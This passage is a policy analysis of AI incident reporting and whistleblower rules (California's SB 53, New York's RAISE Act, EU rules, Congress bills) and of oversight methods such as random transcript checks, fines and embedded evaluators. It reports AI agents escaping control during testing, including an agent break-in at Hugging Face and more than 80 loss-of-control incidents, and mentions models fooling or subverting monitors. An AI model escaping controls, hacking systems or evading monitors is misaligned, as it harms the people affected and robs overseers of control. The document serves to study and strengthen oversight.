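SB 53 improves on older protections by covering catastrophic risks even if they are legal. The "Right to Warn" letter had criticized ordinary whistleblower law for ignoring risks that are still legal. SB 53 also helps employees in court, because once they show that their report probably contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

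Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. The company must send the employee who made a report monthly updates on its investigation and any action taken. Every quarter, it must share the reports with its officers and directors, withholding a report from any officer or director accused in it. This could help where senior managers do not know what their engineers know, as happened at Boeing. But a quarter can be too long to wait. At OpenAI, 46 days passed between the first sign of unapproved internet access and the start of the Hugging Face break-in.

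The definition does not cover many of the people likely to notice a problem first. An engineer who trains models may see one behave strangely but have no responsibility for risk. The definition also does not mention contractors, such as the outside firms that build tests, or former employees.

Suppose 20 people at a developer notice a hazard, of whom 3 are covered. Each has a 2 percent chance of reporting it outside, and legal protection would raise that to 10 percent. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one outside report is:

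| Who has protection | Chance of at least one outside report |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 33% |
| The 3 covered employees | 48% |
| All 20 | 88% |

Colleagues influence one another, so the real differences would be smaller. The example also assumes that protection works, but the evidence for this from accounting fraud was weak.

Employees outside the covered group have some protection. SB 53 leaves in place section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, a general law that protects any employee who reports a legal violation to the government. An engineer who knew that a developer had lied about catastrophic risk, or had broken its own published framework, could therefore report it under that section. These employees have the least protection when they report hazards that break no law.

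Limiting protection to catastrophic risk also leaves out serious problems. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies. Even if she was right about the product, harm to children using a chatbot would not normally meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

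### The dispute over the late amendments

Critics say the legislature weakened SB 53 shortly before passing it. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An earlier article, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), attributes the weakening of the law as a whole to technology industry lobbying.

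The main defence of the bill is that a stronger one might not have become law. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill by the same author, state senator Scott Wiener. Wiener told KQED that he and the governor had worked hard on a bill "that is meaningful and impactful, and that he would sign". Not all the amendments weakened the bill. In July 2025 Wiener added the transparency requirements for the largest companies, following advice from the governor's expert group, according to his announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

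The legislature's findings also state that it wanted to warn the public of serious risks without burdening smaller companies. That aim explains the revenue threshold, but not why a large company's engineers should have less protection than its risk staff. If legislators wanted reports from people able to judge a catastrophic risk, they could have set a standard for the evidence instead of excluding most of the staff.

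Wiener still called the law strong after the Hugging Face break-in. By September he was calling its failure to cover the break-in a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). That month, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026).

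### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, so the two laws have similar definitions. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which the law firm Davis Polk says will share enforcement with the attorney general.

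Accounts of the agreement differ on when the 72 hours start. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) says a company must report if it reasonably believes an incident has occurred. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) says the period starts once the company has determined that one has occurred. Under the second version, a developer could delay its report by weeks by continuing to investigate.

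Unlike California's law, New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. But the state's general labor law protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An engineer who reports a dangerous model could have wider protection in New York than in California, because New York's labor law doesn't require the engineer to work on risk or to show that more than 50 people might be hurt.

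### The EU's duties and reporting channel

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
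- serious harm to property or the environment.

A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for this reporting, counted from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The code gives developers two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. It counts cyberattacks by a model as cybersecurity breaches, so it comes closer than SB 53 to covering the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. The Act applies to models on the EU market, but it is less clear whether it covers a model that a company only tests internally.

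Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large developer, that maximum is at least fifteen times California's.

EU whistleblower law has applied to violations of the AI Act since the same month. It covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, and lets them report directly to a public authority. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example when an authority has failed to act. The AI Office opened an anonymous online channel for reporting violations of the Act in November 2025. Because the law protects only people who report violations, an employee worried about a danger that breaks no rule may not qualify. Many employees of frontier developers also work in the United States, where an EU law can do little to stop a dismissal.

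### Proposals in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that could let someone steal AI technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. Its protection would extend beyond risk staff and catastrophic dangers. Congress had not passed it by August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged legislators to widen the existing proposals.

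Other proposals could weaken the state rules. A House draft in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would also have overridden them, while imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). SB 53 gives way to federal law where the two conflict, so a federal act that doesn't require incident reporting could leave regulators with less information than they get now.

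Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI urged Congress in September to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements. OpenAI wanted developers to be required to give prompt written notice when a model circumvents security controls. Under such a rule, regulators would also learn of escapes in which nobody was hurt, which SB 53 mostly does not cover.

### What a developer has not looked for

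Of the five steps a hazard can pass through, these rules act mainly on two: raising it inside the firm and telling a regulator.

| Rule | Noticing | Raising it inside | Telling a regulator | Telling the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Whatever the developer's own framework promises | Anonymous channel and protection for risk staff | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Yearly totals from 2027 |
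| RAISE Act | Whatever the developer's own framework promises | General labor law | 72 hours | Published frameworks |
| EU rules | Duty to keep track of serious incidents | Internal channels at employers with 50 or more workers | 2 to 15 days under the code | No general duty to publish incidents |
| Federal whistleblower bill | Nothing | Protection from retaliation | Protection for employees who report | Nothing |
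| OpenAI's August proposal | Duty to monitor models in training and evaluation | Nothing | Incident reports under SB 53 | Nothing |

A reporting deadline that starts at discovery does not speed up the reporting of incidents that nobody has looked for. As enacted, SB 53 sets a deadline of 15 days from discovery, although a California Assembly analysis described it as 15 days from the incident. Anthropic did not find the January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 until August, so even if SB 53 had covered it, the deadline would not have started until then. New York's shorter limit would have shortened the delay of more than seven months by 12 days, or about 5 percent.

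Such a deadline can even discourage developers from searching their old transcripts, because any incidents they find may bring bad publicity and lawsuits as well as a duty to report.

Legislators could treat a developer as knowing whatever is in its records, as the American rule for medical devices does. But a large developer has hundreds of millions of transcripts, and a strict version of that rule would make it late in reporting every incident in a transcript nobody had read. A duty to search high-risk transcripts within a fixed time would be more practical. OpenAI's proposal to monitor models in training would be a step toward this. SB 53 already imposes a weak version of the duty. Large developers must publish how they identify critical incidents and can be fined for not following their own plan, but a plan that promises very little could satisfy the requirement.

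SB 53 also does not specify whose discovery of an incident starts the reporting deadline. If only senior leaders' discovery counts, rather than any employee's as under the chemical reporting rule, poor internal communication like OpenAI's before the Hugging Face break-in would postpone the deadline.

### Enforcement so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI said it believed it was complying, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, according to Fortune (2026).

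California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The state wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations.

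The suit also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. Courts may count violations differently, but the orders and the claim on profits are probably the larger threat.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the break-in and would keep sharing information with the attorney general.

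California's lawsuit against OpenAI provides the closest thing to a measure of how often safety concerns inside an AI developer become public. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), so at most about a third had become public. This share doesn't account for severity, and OpenAI may still have been investigating some of the incidents. It also comes from a few months of intense scrutiny, and was probably lower when there was less scrutiny.

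Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and now accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by withholding details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI responded mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is accurate, the regulator learned how many incidents there were but not enough to judge most of them.

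The Federal Trade Commission has also used its general powers over unfair and deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents. Later that month, according to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

California's first official totals are due from January 2027, one for critical safety incidents and one for employees' reports to the attorney general. A very low incident count would be weak evidence that little went wrong in 2026, because the law did not require OpenAI to report even the Hugging Face break-in.

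## Oversight that does not depend on someone speaking up

The combined estimate of the surfacing rate ranged from 7 to 76 percent, so a regulator of AI developers can't count on hearing about most of the serious hazards, or on hearing about them soon. It needs methods that work when no employee speaks up and the company says nothing. Several such methods exist, and some would also help measure the surfacing rate.

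### Fines that allow for the chance of escape

Suppose a company gains *G* by concealing a hazard, perhaps because it avoids a recall or launches a product on time. If a regulator finds out with probability *p* and then imposes a fine *F*, the company expects to pay *pF*. Concealment is a bad bet only if

*F* > *G* / *p*.

If one in three concealed hazards is discovered, as with accounting fraud, the fine must be more than three times the gain to deter concealment. If the fine only equaled the gain, the company would profit two times out of three and break even the third time.

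Late discovery raises the required fine, because a fine in ten years costs a company less than the same fine today. With an annual discount rate of *r* and a delay of *t* years, the fine must exceed *G*(1 + *r*)^*t* / *p*. The table uses a discount rate of 10 percent and takes most of its probabilities from the combined estimate.

| Chance of discovery | Found at once | Found after 5 years | Found after 10 years |
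|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (low estimate) | 14 times the gain | 23 times | 37 times |
| 26% (middle estimate) | 3.8 times | 6.2 times | 10 times |
| 33% (accounting fraud) | 3 times | 4.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 76% (high estimate) | 1.3 times | 2.1 times | 3.4 times |

If a firm had a one-in-three chance of being fined for concealment, California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would deter only concealment worth less than about $333,000 to the firm. A leading developer could probably lose more than that by delaying a launch for a day.

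The formula assumes that whoever hides the hazard weighs the company's gains and losses. Sapa and its parent paid about 26 times the profit on the orders with falsified results, enough to deter a company that weighed the two and expected even a 4 percent chance of being caught. But the laboratory staff who altered the numbers didn't earn that profit or expect to pay that penalty. Holding executives personally liable, as Joseph Sullivan was at Uber, partly addresses this problem.

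Very large fines also give companies a reason to destroy records, and regulators often settle for much less than the maximum. Raising the chance of discovery, *p*, avoids both problems by reducing the fine needed. If *p* rises from one-third to two-thirds, the necessary fine falls from three times the gain to one and a half times.

### Random checks of raw records

An inspector can raise *p* by reading a random sample of records. If a share *q* of records contain an unreported incident, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one such record is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. If 1 percent of records are affected, a sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including one. An inspector who reads 300 records and finds no unreported incidents can be fairly confident that the share is below 1 percent.

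The suppliers that falsified test results would have been easy to catch this way, because their own records still held the true figures.

The most serious AI incidents are much rarer. Anthropic's first review found six affected runs among 141,006. A random sample of 300 of those runs would have had about a 1 percent chance of including one, and inspectors would have had to sample roughly 55,000 for a 95 percent chance. They can use smaller samples if they look where incidents are likely. Suppose one transcript in 10,000 contains an incident, and an automatic scan flags 2 percent of transcripts, including every one with an incident. Inspectors would then need to sample about 600 flagged transcripts for a 95 percent chance of finding an incident, instead of 30,000 from the full set. They should still draw part of the sample from the unflagged transcripts, in case the scan misses some kind of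 incident.

Reviewers can also miss an incident in a transcript they read. If they recognise only half of the incidents, the chance in the first example falls from 95 to 78 percent.

Inspectors have to choose the sample themselves, without warning, from a complete list. Sapa's technicians ran the testing machine properly when auditors visited, and staff at a Kobe Steel plant interfered with the company's own search. An AI developer could send the regulator a short digital fingerprint of each transcript on the day it is created, so that inspectors could later tell whether anyone had changed or removed a transcript.

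Companies would object that transcripts contain customers' conversations and trade secrets. Inspectors could read them on the company's premises, starting with transcripts from the company's own tests and internal agents, where most of the published 2026 incidents happened.

### Periodic look-backs with reduced penalties

A company that is already hiding an old incident has a different calculation to make. Let *D* be the fine if it confesses, *F* the fine if it is caught, and *L* the cost of lawsuits and bad publicity, which it pays either way once the incident is public. Confessing is cheaper if *D* + *L* is less than *p*(*F* + *L*), which means

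*D* < *pF* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

Suppose the full fine is $10 million, other costs are $5 million and the chance of discovery is one in three. Even a complete waiver of the fine would then leave the company no better off for confessing. If random checks raised the chance of discovery to one-half, the company would confess for any fine below $2.5 million. Amnesties therefore work much better alongside inspections, and they work worst for incidents that would bring large lawsuits. The chemical companies' amnesty had this weakness.

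Anthropic searched old transcripts and found incidents that routine monitoring had missed. A regulator could require companies to search their past records in this way every year or two, with a reduced fine for any incidents the company finds and the full fine for any an inspector finds later.

Companies that expect regular amnesties might delay reporting incidents until the next one. To prevent this, the regulator could reduce fines only for incidents that nobody at the company had recognised before the search. If an engineer flagged an incident in March and the company didn't report it until a December search, it would pay the full fine. The regulator would need to see internal alerts and messages to check when each incident was first recognised.

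### Estimating what both sides missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many of a second catch carry marks. The same method works for incidents. Suppose a company lists 40 incidents, an outside evaluator independently finds 25, and 10 are on both lists. The evaluator found 10 of the company's 40, or 25 percent. If it also found 25 percent of all incidents, its 25 finds imply a total of

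40 × 25 / 10 = 100.

The two lists contain 55 different incidents, so about 45 of the estimated 100 are on neither. The estimate of the total is rough, with a standard 95 percent interval of about 60 to 130.

The estimate is also too low when both searches tend to find the same incidents. An agent that crashes a server is easy to notice, while one that quietly copies a password may go undetected. If the overlap rises to 20 for that reason, the formula gives a total of 50, which leaves out the quiet incidents. In an extreme case, both searches could miss another 100 incidents that left no obvious trace. The original lists would be unchanged, so the estimate would still be 100 when the true total was 200.

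A company could cause the same error by steering the evaluator toward incidents it had already listed. The company should therefore give its list to the regulator before the evaluator starts, and the evaluator should choose its own records and tools. If the evaluator deliberately searches only where the company did not look, the two lists will overlap less and the opposite error will occur, making the estimate too high.

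Both sides also need to count in the same units. If one list counted actions and the other counted runs, as the two accounts of the British tests of Mythos 5 did, the overlap would be meaningless. If both sides use the same definitions and search separately, a regulator can usually treat the result as a minimum.

### Evaluators inside the company

The second list could come from an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, staff-like access. Outside evaluators used to test mostly finished models shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

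In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in set categories, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. According to *Anthropic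 Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026), Anthropic decides what falls into those categories, but METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

An early test came three weeks later, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching those conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the categories in its October announcement allowed. METR listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, so readers know where the gaps are but can't check the reasoning.

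The evaluators' access still revealed new information. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain. In it, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered that figure more likely too high than too low, but still thought a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public and private figures barely differ, but the public version left out the uncertainty.

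In November, OpenAI announced its own program in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The program involves METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI agreed to give METR its monitoring records for that run and let it search for failures the monitors missed. This access is close to what the two-list estimate requires. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

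Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in the most detail and says the access is not comparable to an employee's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
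| Redactions | Anthropic can require them | OpenAI can request them, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them |
| Other limits on publishing | Must not reveal what Anthropic redacted | Needs OpenAI's attestation or independent proof to use what employees say | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

The last row matters most for whether concerns reach regulators or the public. A dangerous tendency in an unreleased model is the kind of hazard least likely to come out by other routes, and Transluce will see at least one unreleased model but can't publish results about it. Its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is better than leaving them with the managers responsible, but neither regulators nor the public will see the results about that model. The condition on Apollo Research is milder. An employee's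 remark can still tell the team where to look, and if OpenAI declines to confirm the remark, Apollo Research may say so.

Safety researchers told NPR that the program falls far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees that it does not meet Altman's pledge but welcomes it as a voluntary step.

Gyges (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, its people have close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners, but a bank can't send its examiner away. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff in advance and decides on each request for more access. That pilot ends after six weeks, and a larger one is intended for early 2027. Boeing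 employees who acted for the regulator also depended on the company they were checking, and 39 percent of those surveyed reported undue pressure.

Evaluators whom a company can dismiss are still useful if any dismissal is public, because outsiders would treat it as a warning. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused, and takes no payment for the pilot beyond computing costs and facilities. These protections would be stronger if they were required by law. A public body could choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on developers, and whichever side ended the arrangement early would have to announce it and give reasons.

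OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is reasonable for a flaw criminals could exploit, provided it has a fixed limit and the regulator is told immediately. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were still no standards for evaluators' access or reporting and no settled way to fund evaluators. It aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support such work.

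### Reports on models in internal use

Developers could also report regularly on the models they use internally, whether or not anything has gone wrong, so nobody would first have to decide that an event was serious enough to report.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes questions about capabilities, use, safeguards and governance. For example, a developer would state how long its models work without a person steering them, what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and whether it has tested a model's ability to fool its monitors. It would update its test scores with each major internal model, or every 90 days if that came sooner.

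*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring a new report whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model. Each report would assess the means, motive and opportunity for harm by the model itself and for misuse by insiders. If reports were due only every three months, a model could be announced before any report covered it. Anthropic, for example, used its Mythos Preview model internally from 24 February 2026 and announced it six weeks later, on 7 April.

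Detailed reports could help competitors, or teach a thief or a misaligned model how to avoid the monitors. Both proposals address this by publishing summaries and sending sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders in confidence. Delaney and colleagues would put everything about defences against insiders in a confidential annex. Outside scrutiny of such details can reveal flaws. Charnock and colleagues describe a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

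The company still writes its own report, so officials may have outdated information, as happened with Boeing's MCAS. Inspectors could sample raw records to check some of the answers, such as the share of changes a person reviewed.

### Confidential reports without blame

Aviation has a channel for reporting mistakes that people would otherwise keep to themselves. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a ridge while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same ridge on the same approach. United had warned its pilots, but the warning did not reach the pilots at TWA.

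The FAA set up a reporting program the following year, and NASA began running it in 1976 because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, whose analysts remove the names before sharing the lessons. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally won't fine them or suspend their licence for it. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

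A similar program for AI would suit near misses and faulty test set-ups. The testing firm Irregular worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a mistake in one company's tests could easily recur in another's. A neutral organization running the program could warn every developer without naming the company where the mistake first occurred.

There are only a handful of frontier developers, so readers might guess where a report came from. The host could wait and combine several reports before publishing. A company might also send its worst incidents to the confidential program and claim to have disclosed them. The protection should therefore cover individuals who admit an honest mistake, and leave the company's duty to report to its regulator unchanged. Since people choose whether to take part, the number of reports can't show how common a problem is.

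### What whistleblower channels can still do

Inspectors can read only what someone wrote down, but an employee can tell them that a manager ordered staff to keep a finding out of e-mail, or that a report on internal use is misleading. Employees can also point inspectors to the right records. For example, the technician who wrote to Sapa's plant manager in 2014 could have saved NASA's investigators a year of searching.

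Employees seem to report more when losing their job would cost them less money. In *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that employees complained more to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace-safety agency, after their state raised unemployment benefits. Those benefits would mean little to an AI researcher, but the same reasoning supports a ban on taking back the equity of someone who reports a hazard. Rewards appear to help with fraud, but they are harder to set for safety hazards because a regulator that prevents a disaster recovers no money to share. The regulator could instead fund rewards from fines for concealment.

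Many employees stay silent because they expect nothing to happen, so the people who run a reporting channel also need to tell employees what they did with each report. California law requires monthly updates of this kind for the employees it covers.

A regulator can test a channel in several ways:

- It can send in realistic test reports, with the agreement of a few senior people, and time how long each takes to reach someone able to stop the work.
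- It can take the hazards that random checks turned up and ask whether anyone had already raised them. If employees had known of 30 and reported 12, the internal reporting rate would be 40 percent, with an interval from about 25 to 58 percent.
- A large company can introduce a change, such as a guaranteed reply, in randomly chosen teams first and compare how many substantiated reports each group makes.

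The second test avoids the selection bias in the usual figures, because the inspectors find the hazards without relying on anyone's report.

### The costs of hearing more

More reports can mean less attention to each. Suppose a regulator receives 10,000 reports, of which 100 are serious. If it flags 80 percent of the serious reports and 5 percent of the rest in a first review, investigators get 575 cases, of which only 80 (14 percent) are serious. The other 20 serious reports never reach them. The FAA took five months to arrange an interview with Ed Pierson, so a backlog is a realistic worry.

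Regulators can ask for immediate notice of serious incidents and periodic summaries of minor ones. But summaries can hide incidents from the public. FDA's summary scheme for device makers kept more than a million incidents out of the public database. The summaries should therefore be public, and inspectors should check a sample of the incidents in them for serious cases that companies have classed as minor.

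Each additional recipient of sensitive information increases the risk that it could leak. Foreign governments would be tempted to steal a regulator's file on how each developer monitors its models. Regulators therefore have reason to read such material on the company's premises and copy little of it. The risk of leaks is a weaker reason to withhold the number, dates and severity of incidents, because these reveal little about how to cause one.

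The hardest problem is the effect on candour. Engineers who know that an inspector may read their messages may write fewer of them, or discuss awkward subjects in person instead. Much of what Congress learned about the 737 MAX came from frank e-mails and minutes that more guarded employees might never have written. Regulators can limit this effect by penalising late or false reports and destroyed records, and by not treating an engineer's early doubt as proof that the company knew of a hazard. They can also rely more on automatic logs, which an agent's software produces however guarded the staff are. No one has measured how much candour would be lost.

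### If most hazards already surface

If 76 percent of concerns surfaced, and did so promptly, a fine of 1.3 times the gain would be enough to deter a firm. Extra reporting duties would then reveal fewer new hazards, but would produce just as many trivial reports and make staff just as guarded. The regulator could spend less on searching and more on acting quickly on the concerns that already reach it.

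A high average would hide differences between types of hazard. If 90 percent of incidents with an outside victim reached regulators or the public, but only 10 percent of dangerous tendencies in unreleased models did, the overall rate would be 74 percent if four-fifths of all hazards were of the first kind. In that case, a regulator could spend less effort on incidents with victims and keep evaluators and inspectors working on unreleased models.

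It makes sense to start with random checks and comparisons of independent lists, because they are useful whether companies report most serious concerns or only a few, and they help to estimate the share reported. A regulator could set modest fines and reporting duties at first, and tighten them if inspectors kept finding serious incidents that staff had known about and nobody had reported. For example, if inspectors found 30 serious hazards that staff had known about, and the company had already reported 27 of them, the regulator would have good reason to inspect less often, but if the company had reported only 5, the regulator would have to raise the fines.
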